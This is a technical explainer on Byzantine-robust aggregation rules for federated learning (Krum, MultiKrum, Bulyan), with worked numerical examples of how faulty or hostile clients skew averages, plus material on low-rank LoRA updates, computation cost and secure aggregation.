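# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning: Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan and the distance between low-rank updates

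## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and why averaging is not enough

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server holds the shared model. The clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies, train it on their own data and send back only their proposed changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which used typed text and photos on phones as its motivating examples.

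Because the server never sees the training data, it can do little to check each client's proposal. It usually averages the proposals, which lets one faulty or hostile client move the shared model by any amount in any direction. Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less affected by such clients. Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan are three such rules, and all three evaluate a proposal by its distance from the others.

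### One round of training

At the start of a round the server picks $n$ clients and sends them the current parameters, a long vector $x_t$. Client $i$ trains on its own data and returns a client update $u_i$, a vector of the same length. The server feeds the $n$ updates to an aggregation rule $F$ and moves the model:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,F(u_1,\dots,u_n),$$

where $\gamma$ is the server's step size. Then the next round begins. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a typical phone application involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A federation of institutions typically has 2 to 100 clients in all, and most of them take part every time.

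What goes into $u_i$ depends on how much work the client does between messages. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, the client computes one gradient at $x_t$ (the direction in which its own loss rises fastest) and sends that, and the server steps the opposite way. In FedAvg the client takes several gradient steps by itself and reports how far it got. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, write this out for $K$ local steps of size $\eta$: the client starts from $x_{i,0}=x_t$, repeats $x_{i,k+1}=x_{i,k}-\eta\,g_{i,k}$ with a fresh gradient $g_{i,k}$ each time, and sends

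$$u_i = x_{i,K}-x_t .$$

With $K=1$ this is one gradient multiplied by $-\eta$, so FedSGD is the special case.

Local steps reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with synchronised gradient descent. But during these steps each client's model drifts towards whatever suits its own data, so honest updates end up farther apart. Taking $K$ local steps partly compensates for this, because an honest update is roughly an average of $K$ noisy gradients and much of the noise cancels. Allouah and colleagues prove that, with carefully chosen step sizes, the lasting error that Byzantine clients cause can shrink as $K$ grows.

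A distance-based rule depends little on the format of the messages clients send. If clients send their whole local models $x_t+u_i$, the difference between any two is still $u_i-u_j$, because $x_t$ cancels. A step size common to all clients multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the order of the distances stays the same. Taking several local steps affects the distances, but only because it changes the updates themselves.

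### The threat model

A Byzantine client may send anything. The term comes from 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on distributed systems whose parts fail in arbitrary ways. Besides malice, *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists software bugs, hardware bugs and poisoned data as causes.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Krum, makes the assumptions that most later work shares. Of the $n$ clients, up to $f$ are Byzantine. The server is reliable but does not know which clients are Byzantine. The Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and what the honest clients are sending, and can use this knowledge to coordinate what they send. A client that sends nothing is treated as having sent the zero vector. *ProDiGy* (2025), *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025)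 and *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still assume full knowledge and collusion.

Few real attackers have all these powers. Someone with one phone among hundreds of millions may join a single round and never see another client's update, whereas one compromised member of a ten-hospital federation takes part continuously and receives every version of the model. Assuming the worst is still useful because a rule that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones. Poisoned data, for example, harms the model only through the update it produces, so a rule that withstands arbitrary updates withstands poisoned data too.

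No aggregation rule can help once half the clients are Byzantine. Suppose five of ten clients send 0 and the other five send 1. Either group could be the honest one, and the server cannot tell which from the ten numbers. The rules in this literature therefore all require $f<n/2$, and some require a larger honest majority.

The threat model covers attacks that wreck training in general, but it also leaves a gap for backdoors, which make the model misbehave on a few chosen inputs and leave it accurate elsewhere. A backdoor may need only modest updates that resemble honest ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reports an experiment in which attackers who held 10% of the devices planted one despite anomaly detection at the server, and warns that defences against general sabotage often miss such attacks.

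### Why the server cannot simply check the data

Methods for finding and removing bad data in centralised training need the data itself, or a clean sample that resembles it, but federated learning is designed to keep clients' data away from the server. Even innocent mistakes are hard to find. If a client's software inverts the pixels of its images before training, an engineer with access to the images would notice quickly, but the server receives only a vector of parameter changes.

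The server also cannot check the clients' work by redoing it. Blanchard and colleagues consider having several machines compute on the same sample and comparing the results, but reject this because repeating the computation defeats the purpose of distributing it. In federated learning, it would also require clients to share their data. The 2019 survey lists proofs that a client computed its update correctly, using cryptography or special hardware in the phone, among its open research directions.

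The server can therefore judge clients only by their updates, which are ambiguous. An unusual update may come from a hostile client or from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only the sum of the updates, so that nobody can reconstruct a client's data from its individual update. *CQSA* (2026) notes that this also limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine behaviour. A rule that compares updates pair by pair, such as Krum in its plain form, cannot run on a sum and needs the server to see each update. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) approximates a robust average through repeated secure averages, which takes about three times as much communication. But the method assumes that every client follows the cryptographic protocol, which a Byzantine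 client need not do.

### One client controls any fixed average

Blanchard and colleagues show that averaging fails completely against a single Byzantine client, and that no other choice of fixed weights does better. Take any rule of the form

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\lambda_1u_1+\dots+\lambda_nu_n,$$

where every weight $\lambda_i$ is a fixed non-zero number. The plain average has $\lambda_i=1/n$, and FedAvg weights each client by its share of the data. Let client $n$ be Byzantine, and let $U$ be whatever vector it wants the server to adopt. It sends

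$$u_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_iu_i\Bigr).$$

Substitute this into the rule. The honest terms cancel and $F=U$, which completes the proof.

Suppose each update is a single number. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker who controls the fifth client wants the average to be −10. The honest values add up to 4, so the attacker sends $5\times(-10)-4=-54$. The server computes $(4-54)/5=-10$ and moves the model ten times as far as the honest clients would have, in the opposite direction.

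The attacker can make the result exactly $U$ only if it knows the other updates. Without that knowledge, it can still move the result arbitrarily far, because each unit it adds to its own value shifts the result by $\lambda_n$. If $\lambda_n$ is small, the attacker only has to send a larger value. The server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would have to know already which client is Byzantine.

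A server should discard a value of −54, but one that does so no longer uses a linear rule, because a client's weight now depends on what the clients sent. A cut-off for absurd values is also a weak defence on its own. If the fifth client sends −1, the average drops from 1.0 to 0.6, and the client can do this in every round. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that attackers who keep to moderate values are hard to detect and can still reduce performance significantly.

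### What a robust rule should aim at

If the server knew who was honest, it would average the honest updates and ignore the rest. That ideal result is the yardstick for every rule. Write $H$ for the set of honest clients and $|H|$ for their number. The honest average is

$$\bar u_H=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}u_i .$$

Distance here means Euclidean distance, $\|u_i-u_j\|$: subtract one update from the other, square every entry of the difference, add up the squares and take the square root. When an update consists of several matrices, all their entries go into the same sum. The honest spread is the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own average,

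$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|u_i-\bar u_H\|^2 .$$

In the example above, the honest average is 1.0 and the honest spread is $(0.01+0+0+0.01)/4=0.005$. The server can't compute either value because it doesn't know $H$, so they are used only to analyze a rule. Allouah and colleagues (2023) grade rules by their worst-case squared error from the honest average, relative to the honest spread.

The spread of honest updates matters because an attacker can hide within it. If all honest clients sent the same vector, any different vector would have to come from a Byzantine client. In practice, honest updates differ, partly because each client trains on a random sample of its data and partly because clients hold different kinds of data (heterogeneity). The server therefore cannot use distance alone to tell a Byzantine update from the honest ones if it lies about as far from the honest average as they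 do.

Three simple rules already stay close to the honest average in the example, and they serve as the usual points of comparison for Krum and its relatives:

- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the middle one of the $n$ values.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values of each parameter and averages what remains.
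- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. (The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, which gives remote points far more pull.)

The median of the values −54, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, with one value cut from each end, is about 0.97. The geometric median is the same as the median in one dimension, and it tolerates arbitrary corruption of just under half the points.

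The first two rules handle each parameter separately, so with many parameters they ignore how the values in one update belong together. Suppose three clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The middle value of each coordinate is 0, so the coordinate-wise median is the zero vector, even though every client sent a nonzero update. The geometric median of the same three points is their average, $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. It is based on distances between whole updates, which depend on all the parameters together. Krum also uses such distances, but it returns an update that one of the clients sent.

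### Low-rank updates

All this treats an update as one long vector. For large language models that vector is often too long to send, and clients commonly send something more compact. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It is a form of fine-tuning, that is, of further training an existing model for a particular task. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ of the model, with $p$ rows and $q$ columns. LoRA keeps $W_0$ frozen and learns a change to it in the form of a product:

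$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ is a $p\times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r\times q$ matrix, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $p$ and $q$. Training adjusts only the two thin factors. $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so the product is zero at first and the model begins unchanged. Hu and colleagues also multiply the product by a constant, $\alpha/r$, to reduce retuning when the rank changes. After training one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and for all, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent Bayesian variant, still starts from the same construction.

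For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a full update has $4096^2=16{,}777{,}216$ entries. At rank 16, the two factors together have $2\times4096\times16=131{,}072$ entries, 128 times fewer. The loss in quality can be negligible. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and reached an average score of 89.0 by training 0.8 million parameters, compared with a published score of 88.9 for training all 355 million.

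This saving matters more in federated fine-tuning than in most other uses, because clients upload updates in every round, often over poor connections. In a synchronous round, every client has to wait for the slowest one. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites a Cisco estimate that some 30% of edge devices still depend on 2G or 3G networks, at less than 10 megabits per second. At 10 megabits per second and two bytes per number, a full update to the matrix above takes 27 seconds to upload, while its factors take 0.2 seconds. A full update to a model with seven billion parameters would take more than three hours.

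Memory is the other constraint, and LoRA eases it because the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, stores extra numbers for each weight it trains but none for frozen weights. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The client must still hold the frozen model, so the largest models remain too big for a phone.

With LoRA, each client sends the server a pair of factors $(B_i,A_i)$ instead of a single vector. The server can measure distances between the factors or between their products $B_iA_i$. These distances can differ greatly, because infinitely many factor pairs give the same product (the gauge freedom of the factors).

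## Running Krum and MultiKrum

Once the server has a distance for every pair of clients, the remaining steps of Krum and MultiKrum are the same whether the updates are long vectors or low-rank matrices.

### The steps

Before the round the server sets $f$, the number of Byzantine clients it wants to tolerate. When the $n$ updates have arrived, it runs Krum as Blanchard and colleagues define it:

1. Compute the squared distance $\|u_i-u_j\|^2$ for every pair of clients.
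2. For each client $i$, find the $n-f-2$ other clients whose updates lie nearest to $u_i$. Call this set $N_i$.
3. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the client's Krum score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|u_i-u_j\|^2 .$$

4. Return the update with the lowest score. If several clients tie, take the one with the smallest client number.

MultiKrum differs only in step 4, where it returns the average of the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=1$ it is Krum. (The historical Krum was a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.)

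With seven clients and $f=2$, each score has $7-2-2=3$ terms. In this example, clients 1 to 5 are honest, while clients 6 and 7 are Byzantine and send the same vector.

| Client | Update | Three smallest squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 4 | (1.0, −0.1) | 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 |
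| 5 | (1.2, 0) | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 6 (Byzantine) | (−5, 5) | 0, 58.82, 61.00 | 119.82 |
| 7 (Byzantine) | (−5, 5) | 0, 58.82, 61.00 | 119.82 |

Krum returns client 1's update, (1.0, 0). MultiKrum with $m=5$ averages clients 1 to 5 and returns (1.04, 0.02), which in this example is exactly the honest average. The plain average of all seven is about (−0.69, 1.44), so its first coordinate has the wrong sign. The squared distance from Krum's output to the honest average is 0.002, an eighth of the honest spread of 0.016.

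More careful attackers could both send (0.85, 0) instead. Each would then have a score of 0.035, lower than any honest client's, and Krum would return (0.85, 0). So Krum can pick a Byzantine update, and the server can't tell from the output that it has. But to be selected, the attackers would have to move close to the honest updates, and the result would be only 0.19 away from the honest average.

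### Why only the nearest neighbours count

A simpler rule would select the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat it. Suppose client 6 sends (−100, 0) and client 7 sends (−15.8, 0.017), which is the average of all seven updates, including its own. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the rule is certain to select client 7's update. Client 6's update pulls that average away from the honest updates, and the farther out it is, the farther it moves the result. The attack fails against Krum because client 7's three nearest neighbours are honest clients more than 16 units away, which gives it a score of about 843, while the honest scores stay as they were.

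The server could examine every group of $n-f$ updates and keep the one with the smallest diameter, which is the largest distance between any two members. Remote vectors cannot influence this choice, but the number of groups grows exponentially. With 100 clients and $f=10$, there are about 17 trillion. Krum also looks for a tight group, but examines only one per client.

### Why $f$ copies cannot fill their own neighbour lists

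Identical vectors are at distance zero from each other, so colluding clients that all send the same vector get some free neighbours. There are too few of them. Each of $f$ copies has $f-1$ companions, while its score needs $n-f-2$ neighbours. At least

$$(n-f-2)-(f-1)=n-2f-1$$

of those neighbours must be honest. Krum requires $n>2f+2$, which makes this number at least 2. In the table it is exactly 2, and those two honest neighbours contribute the whole of the 119.82.

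Each honest client has at least $n-f-1$ honest peers, one more than it needs to fill its list of nearest neighbours, so distant attackers cannot raise its score. Krum selects a Byzantine update only if its score, which includes distances to honest neighbours, is at least as low as every honest client's.

Krum fails to protect against attackers when there are too few clients. Without clients 4 and 5, the example has $n=5$ and $f=2$, so each list holds $5-2-2=1$ neighbour. The three honest clients score 0.02 each, the two attackers score 0, and Krum returns (−5, 5).

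A small change to the rule fixes this. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) scores each update by its $n-f$ nearest points, counting the update itself. That leaves $n-f-1$ other clients, one more than in the 2017 rule. A copy then has at least $(n-f-1)-(f-1)=n-2f$ honest neighbours, so it has at least one whenever $n>2f$. In the five-client example, the honest scores become 0.04, 0.06 and 0.06, the attackers' scores rise to 58.82, and the rule selects client 1 again. The list cannot be any longer, because an honest client can count on only $n-f-1$ other honest clients.

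The requirement therefore falls from $n>2f+2$ to $n>2f$, the weakest any rule can have. Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether their condition could be weakened. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) had already analysed a variant, Krum\*, that works for every $f<n/2$.

Bareilles and colleagues also divide each score by $n-f$, which leaves the order unchanged. They describe their rule as the same as the original, but the extra neighbour can change the winner, as the five-client example shows. MultiKrum is available in Flower, a common framework for federated learning, and *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* cites the 2017 paper as its basis. Anyone who uses ready-made code should check which version it implements. The seven-client example is a quick test, because client 1 should score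 0.05 with three neighbours and 0.09 with four, before any division.

### One pass or several

In Blanchard and colleagues' first description of averaging several updates, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has $m$ to average. Their procedure requires $n-m>2f+2$.

The seven-client example shows why the number of runs needs a limit. The first run picks client 1. Six clients remain, so each list holds two neighbours, and the second run picks client 2. Five clients then remain, so each list holds only one neighbour. The attackers therefore score 0, and the third run picks one of them. Removing an honest client from the pool increases the attackers' share of it and, because $f$ stays fixed, also shortens the lists.

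MultiKrum, as later papers define it, computes the scores once and selects the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. On the same data it picks all five honest clients, because every score is computed from the full set of updates. Blanchard and colleagues mention this version as an alternative but do not prove its resilience. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report that accompanies the training framework AggregaThor, gives a proof using the 2017 paper's definition of resilience. Bareilles and colleagues call theirs the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but it is the first only for the newer criterion they use, the robustness coefficient. Their result covers any $m$ up to $n-f$ when $n>2f$.

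### How many updates to average

Krum returns one client's update and discards the other $n-1$. If honest updates are independent noisy estimates of the same gradient, averaging $m$ of them divides the variance by $m$. With 100 clients and no attacker, the plain average therefore has a hundredth of the variance of a single update. Krum gives up most of this reduction in every round, even when no client is malicious.

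The value of $m$ must not exceed $n-f$. If $f$ clients are Byzantine, any larger $m$ forces the server to include at least one of them, however far away its vector is. In the seven-client example, $m=6$ gives about (0.03, 0.85), and the attackers could make the error arbitrarily large by sending a more distant vector.

A larger $m$ between these limits usually helps even when some attackers' updates are selected, because the honest updates dilute them. When both attackers send (0.85, 0), MultiKrum with $m=5$ selects their updates along with those of clients 1, 3 and 4, and returns (0.92, 0). This is 0.12 from the honest average, compared with 0.19 for Krum.

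Bareilles and colleagues construct a case with seven clients and one parameter in which the opposite happens. Two honest clients send −1, three honest clients send 0, and two Byzantine clients send 0.99. The clients at 0 score 0.98, the attackers score 1.96, and the honest clients at −1 score 2.00. MultiKrum with $m=5$ therefore selects both attackers and excludes both clients at −1. It returns about 0.40, while the honest average is −0.40. With $m$ of 3 or less, the result is 0, which is about half as far from the honest average.

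In that case the attackers only had to be slightly closer to the centre than the honest clients at the edge, and each attacker selected displaced an honest client. Lowering $m$ keeps the attackers out but still excludes the clients at −1.

On balance, $m=n-f$ is a sensible default. Bareilles and colleagues prove an upper bound on MultiKrum's worst-case error that is flat for small $m$, then falls, and is lowest at $m=n-f$. But if the server sets $f$ too low, $m=n-f$ exceeds the number of honest clients, so the average must include at least one attacker.

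### What the experiments found

The first version of the Krum paper, from March 2017, has no experiments. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, added small-scale ones. According to the 2017 NIPS reviews of the submitted manuscript, the data were MNIST, with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and spambase, with 4,601 emails. The model for MNIST was a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network. The main experiment compared Krum with plain averaging, first with no Byzantine workers and then with 33% of them. Each honest worker computed its gradient on just 3 examples.

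Krum withstood the attack that made averaging fail, but without an attack it lagged far behind averaging. Each worker's batch held only three examples, which probably accounts for much of this gap, since an average over $n$ workers draws on $3n$ examples and Krum's output draws on 3. Larger batches reduce the noise in each update. One experiment used the error at round 500 to measure how much accuracy Krum gives up for robustness. A referee objected that even at 100 examples per round, 500 rounds cover only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, so the comparison captures an early stage of training.

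The MultiKrum experiment used only $m=n-f$. The same referee found this choice generous, because a real server does not know how many clients are Byzantine, and asked for curves with other values of $m$. Another referee voted against the paper, arguing that nobody would accept Krum's loss of accuracy without being sure that a third of the machines were hostile. That is a fair objection to Krum with $m=1$ in a data centre, where the owner controls the machines, but it is weaker in federated learning, where anyone with a phone may be able to join.

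Later work mostly uses MultiKrum. Bareilles and colleagues cite comparisons from the original paper and three papers from 2025, and report that MultiKrum beats Krum in both robustness and training speed in all of them. Some recent studies no longer test Krum. The evidence for averaging several updates is consistent, but it comes from particular attacks, and the example with −1, 0 and 0.99 shows that an attacker who knows $m$ can do better than these.

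### Cost

Blanchard and colleagues give the running time as order $n^2(d+\log n)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in an update. Computing the distances takes order $n^2d$ time and sorting them takes order $n^2\log n$, which is negligible once $d$ reaches the millions.

A hundred clients give 4,950 pairs of updates. Each squared distance takes about $3d$ operations (subtract, square, add), so with a million parameters, computing all the distances takes about 15 billion operations, or roughly a second on an ordinary processor. With 5,000 clients in a round, there are 12.5 million pairs, about 2,500 times as many. Repeating the selection $m$ times need not take $m$ times as much computation, because the distances between the remaining updates do not change and the server can store them.

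For very large models, memory becomes a problem before arithmetic does. A hundred full updates to a model with seven billion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per number. Squared distances add up across layers, so instead of holding all the updates in memory, the server can load one layer at a time from every client and add that layer's contribution to the distance table.

Projection can reduce the work further by replacing each update with a much shorter vector while roughly preserving distances. The textbook method multiplies every update by the same dense random matrix. For 100 clients, projecting to about 1,600 numbers keeps all 4,950 squared distances within 20% of their true values with 99% probability, whatever the size of $d$. But this projection takes 160,000 multiplications per parameter, compared with 4,950 for computing the distances directly.

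A sparse projection lets the server estimate the distances between updates without comparing every pair in full. The server assigns each parameter at random to one of $k$ buckets, gives it a random sign, and adds up the signed values in each bucket, which takes one pass through each update. It then computes the distances from these sums. With $k=10{,}000$, the standard error of an estimated squared distance is at most 1.4%. For 100 clients and a billion parameters, the number of operations falls roughly a hundredfold.

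Small errors in the distances do little harm to the selection. If every squared distance is within 20% of the truth, the update that Krum picks has a true score of at most $1.2/0.8=1.5$ times the lowest. The server should draw the random assignment only after the updates have arrived. A Byzantine client that knew it in advance could choose a harmful change whose parts cancel within each bucket, so that its projection looks harmless. The server uses the short vectors only to select updates, then returns or averages the full ones.

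### Computing distances under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but Krum needs only the distances between them, which the clients can compute jointly from secret shares of the updates. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) builds such a scheme around MultiKrum.

It uses secret sharing. To hide a number $w$, a client picks a random number $z$, forms the polynomial $w+zx$, and gives each other client its value at a different non-zero point $x$. Any two of those clients can compute $w$ by combining their values, but one client alone learns nothing about it. If the polynomial has $T$ random coefficients instead of one, even $T$ colluding clients learn nothing. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, so clients first round their updates to whole numbers.

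An earlier scheme called BREA shares each update in this way and computes distances on the shares, but every share is as long as the update itself. ByzSecAgg cuts the update into $K$ pieces and puts them all into one polynomial, so each share is only $1/K$ as long. The difficulty is then to recover distances from the shares. Take $K=2$ and one random mask, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the two halves of $u_i-u_j$. Every client shares its update twice, with the pieces in opposite order the second time. The differences between client $i$'s and client $j$'s polynomials are

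$$\delta_1+\delta_2x+zx^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_2+\delta_1x+z'x^2 .$$

The coefficient of $x$ in the inner product of these two is $\|\delta_1\|^2+\|\delta_2\|^2$, which equals $\|u_i-u_j\|^2$. The random masks $z$ and $z'$ appear only in terms of degree 2 or higher, so they don't affect this coefficient.

Each client uses its shares to evaluate this inner product at its own point, then adds noise that hides all the other coefficients. The server collects the values, reconstructs the polynomial and reads off the squared distance. It then runs MultiKrum and announces which clients it selected. Every client adds up its shares of the selected updates and sends the result to the server, which uses these results to recover the sum of the updates.

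Byzantine clients may also cheat during the protocol. Each client therefore publishes a cryptographic commitment to its update at the start, which stops it from sharing one vector in the first round and a different one in the second. The server decodes the distances with an error-correcting code that tolerates up to $A$ false answers if at least $2(K+T+A)-1$ clients reply.

All this takes extra bandwidth. With 100 clients, a million parameters, and a design that tolerates 10 Byzantine clients, 10 colluding clients and 10 dropouts, the formulas of Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues allow $K$ to be as high as 25. Each client then sends about 8 million numbers per round with ByzSecAgg and about 100 million with BREA, compared with one million if it uploaded its update directly. The commitments of all clients together come to 11,300 numbers with ByzSecAgg and a billion with BREA.

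The server learns the sum of the selected updates and all the pairwise distances. The distances reveal the arrangement of the updates up to rotation, reflection and a shift, so the server can see, for instance, that two hospitals have very similar updates and a third hospital's is different. If the server also colludes with a client that sends the zero vector, it learns the length of everyone else's update. For a model with millions of parameters, this is still far less information than the updates themselves contain.

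Plain Krum would undo most of the privacy protection of secure aggregation, because with $m=1$ the "sum" of the selected updates is one client's update, which the server receives in full. A large $m$ therefore also protects privacy. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues require $m<n-2f-2$, which allows at most 77 of the 100 clients in the example. They rely on the 2017 paper for robustness, although that paper did not prove that one-pass selection is robust.

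Other schemes avoid pairwise distances between individual clients. Some divide the clients into random groups, aggregate securely within each group and compare only the group results. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues point out that smaller groups make a Byzantine update easier to detect but give each member less privacy. ELSA splits every update between two servers in separate trust domains, so it is practical only where two separate operators exist.

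## Running Bulyan

Krum and MultiKrum score an update by its total distance from the others, which can hide a large error in a single parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) described this weakness in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and proposed Bulyan to limit it. Bulyan selects updates by distance, much like MultiKrum, then combines them one parameter at a time, leaving out the values farthest from the median.

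### How a total distance hides one large error

Suppose each update has 10,000 coordinates, one per parameter, and each coordinate of an honest update is a shared value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two honest updates then has a variance of $2\times0.01^2=0.0002$ in each coordinate, so their expected squared distance is 2. Because the sum has so many terms, nearly all honest pairs have a squared distance between 1.9 and 2.1.

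Now suppose a Byzantine client sends the honest average with 1 added to one coordinate. That offset is 100 standard deviations, so it is easy to notice in that coordinate. But the squared distance from this update to an honest one is also about 2, because the honest client's noise contributes $10{,}000\times0.0001=1$ and the offset contributes the other 1. The Byzantine update has no noise of its own, so the offset only adds as much squared distance as a second honest client's noise would.

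The same calculation works for any number of coordinates $d$ and any noise level $s$ per coordinate. Two honest updates lie at squared distance $2ds^2$, and an update with offset $a$ in one coordinate lies at $ds^2+a^2$ from an honest one. The attacker is no farther away than an honest client as long as

$$ds^2+a^2\le 2ds^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a\le s\sqrt d .$$

The largest error that can stay hidden therefore grows with the square root of the number of parameters, $d$. With a million parameters, it is 1,000 standard deviations. Other distances have a similar problem. *Cronus* (2019) notes that if the distance adds up $p$-th powers instead of squares, the largest hidden error grows with the $p$-th root of $d$.

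A single honest update also lies at squared distance 1 from the honest average in this example, so Krum makes an error of that size even when it picks an honest client. But honest noise points in a new direction each round and largely cancels out, while an attacker can push the same parameter the same way every round. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this is enough to steer a neural network to a useless model, because its loss function has many points where training can settle. A proof that training converges does not rule this out.

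### The two stages

Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients. In its original form, the server does the following:

1. Run Krum on the received updates, move the winner to a selected set, and repeat on the rest until the set holds $n-2f$ updates.
2. For each coordinate separately, find the median of the $n-2f$ selected values and average the $n-4f$ values nearest to it.

Another robust rule, such as the geometric median, can replace Krum in step 1. If that rule returns a point that no client sent, the server selects the update nearest to that point.

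As an example of step 2, suppose $n=7$ and $f=1$, so the server has selected five updates. In one coordinate their values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.04, 1.1 and 3.0, and the last comes from an attacker. The median is 1.04. The three values nearest the median are 1.04 itself, 1.0 and 1.1, and their average is about 1.047. The plain average of all five is 1.408.

Step 2 resembles the trimmed mean and gives the same answer in this example, but Bulyan drops the $2f$ values farthest from the median even if they all lie on one side of it. Both rules also discard honest values. In the example, they drop 0.9 as well as 3.0.

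### Why Bulyan needs $4f+3$ clients

Selection by distance may include all $f$ Byzantine updates, especially over repeated runs of Krum, so step 2 must work even when it does. The median stays between honest values only if honest updates form a majority of the selected set, so the set needs at least $2f+1$ members.

Krum, in its 2017 form, needs at least $2f+3$ updates to choose from. If the server selects $k$ updates one after another, the last run has $n-k+1$ left in the pool, so Krum's condition holds throughout only when $k\le n-2f-2$. A value of $k$ that meets both requirements exists only if

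$$n-2f-2\ \ge\ 2f+1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge 4f+3 .$$

The original choice of $k=n-2f$ exceeds this limit by two, so the last two runs of Krum have too few updates. With seven clients and $f=1$, the fifth run has three updates left and a neighbour list of length $3-1-2=0$. Every score is then zero, and Krum breaks the tie by client number. Step 2 still works because it allows for $f$ bad choices.

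Papers differ on how many updates Bulyan selects and how many values it then averages in each coordinate. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects $n-2f$ updates and averages $n-4f$ values. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) selects $n-2f-2$ and averages $n-4f-2$. With the smallest permitted number of clients, $n=4f+3$, the second version averages a single value, so it returns the coordinate-wise median of the selected updates. For example, with seven clients and $f=1$, it selects three updates and returns their coordinate-wise median.

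### The bound on each coordinate

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that an attacker can move any one coordinate of Bulyan's output by at most order $\sigma/\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest noise over the whole vector. If the noise is spread evenly, $\sigma/\sqrt d$ is the noise in one coordinate. In the example with $d = 10{,}000$ coordinates and $\sigma = 1$, it is 0.01. Krum allows an error of order $\sigma$ in a single coordinate.

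In each coordinate, honest values form a majority of the selected ones, so the median lies within their range, and no honest value is farther from the median than the width of that range. At least $n-3f$ of the selected values are honest, and the server averages only the $n-4f$ values closest to the median, so it never includes a value farther away than that width. Attackers can still get values into the average, but only values close to the honest ones.

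An example with 39 clients, nine of them Byzantine, and the same 10,000 coordinates shows how much this helps. All nine attackers send the same vector, the honest average plus an offset of total length 1. They can put the whole offset into one coordinate or add 0.01, one standard deviation, to every coordinate. Both vectors are equally far from the honest updates, so Krum ranks either of them above an honest update. The table gives approximately how far the offset moves each rule's output, assuming bell-shaped noise and that all nine attackers pass Bulyan's selection.

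| Where the attackers put the offset | Krum | MultiKrum, $m=30$ | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a single coordinate | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

MultiKrum averages nine attackers with 21 honest clients, so $9/30$ of the offset reaches the aggregate whether the attack is concentrated or spread out. Bulyan almost eliminates the concentrated attack but does three times worse than MultiKrum against the spread-out one. There, the nine Byzantine values among the 21 selected in each coordinate sit together slightly above the honest average and pull the median towards them. Bulyan then averages the three values nearest to the median, which are often all Byzantine.

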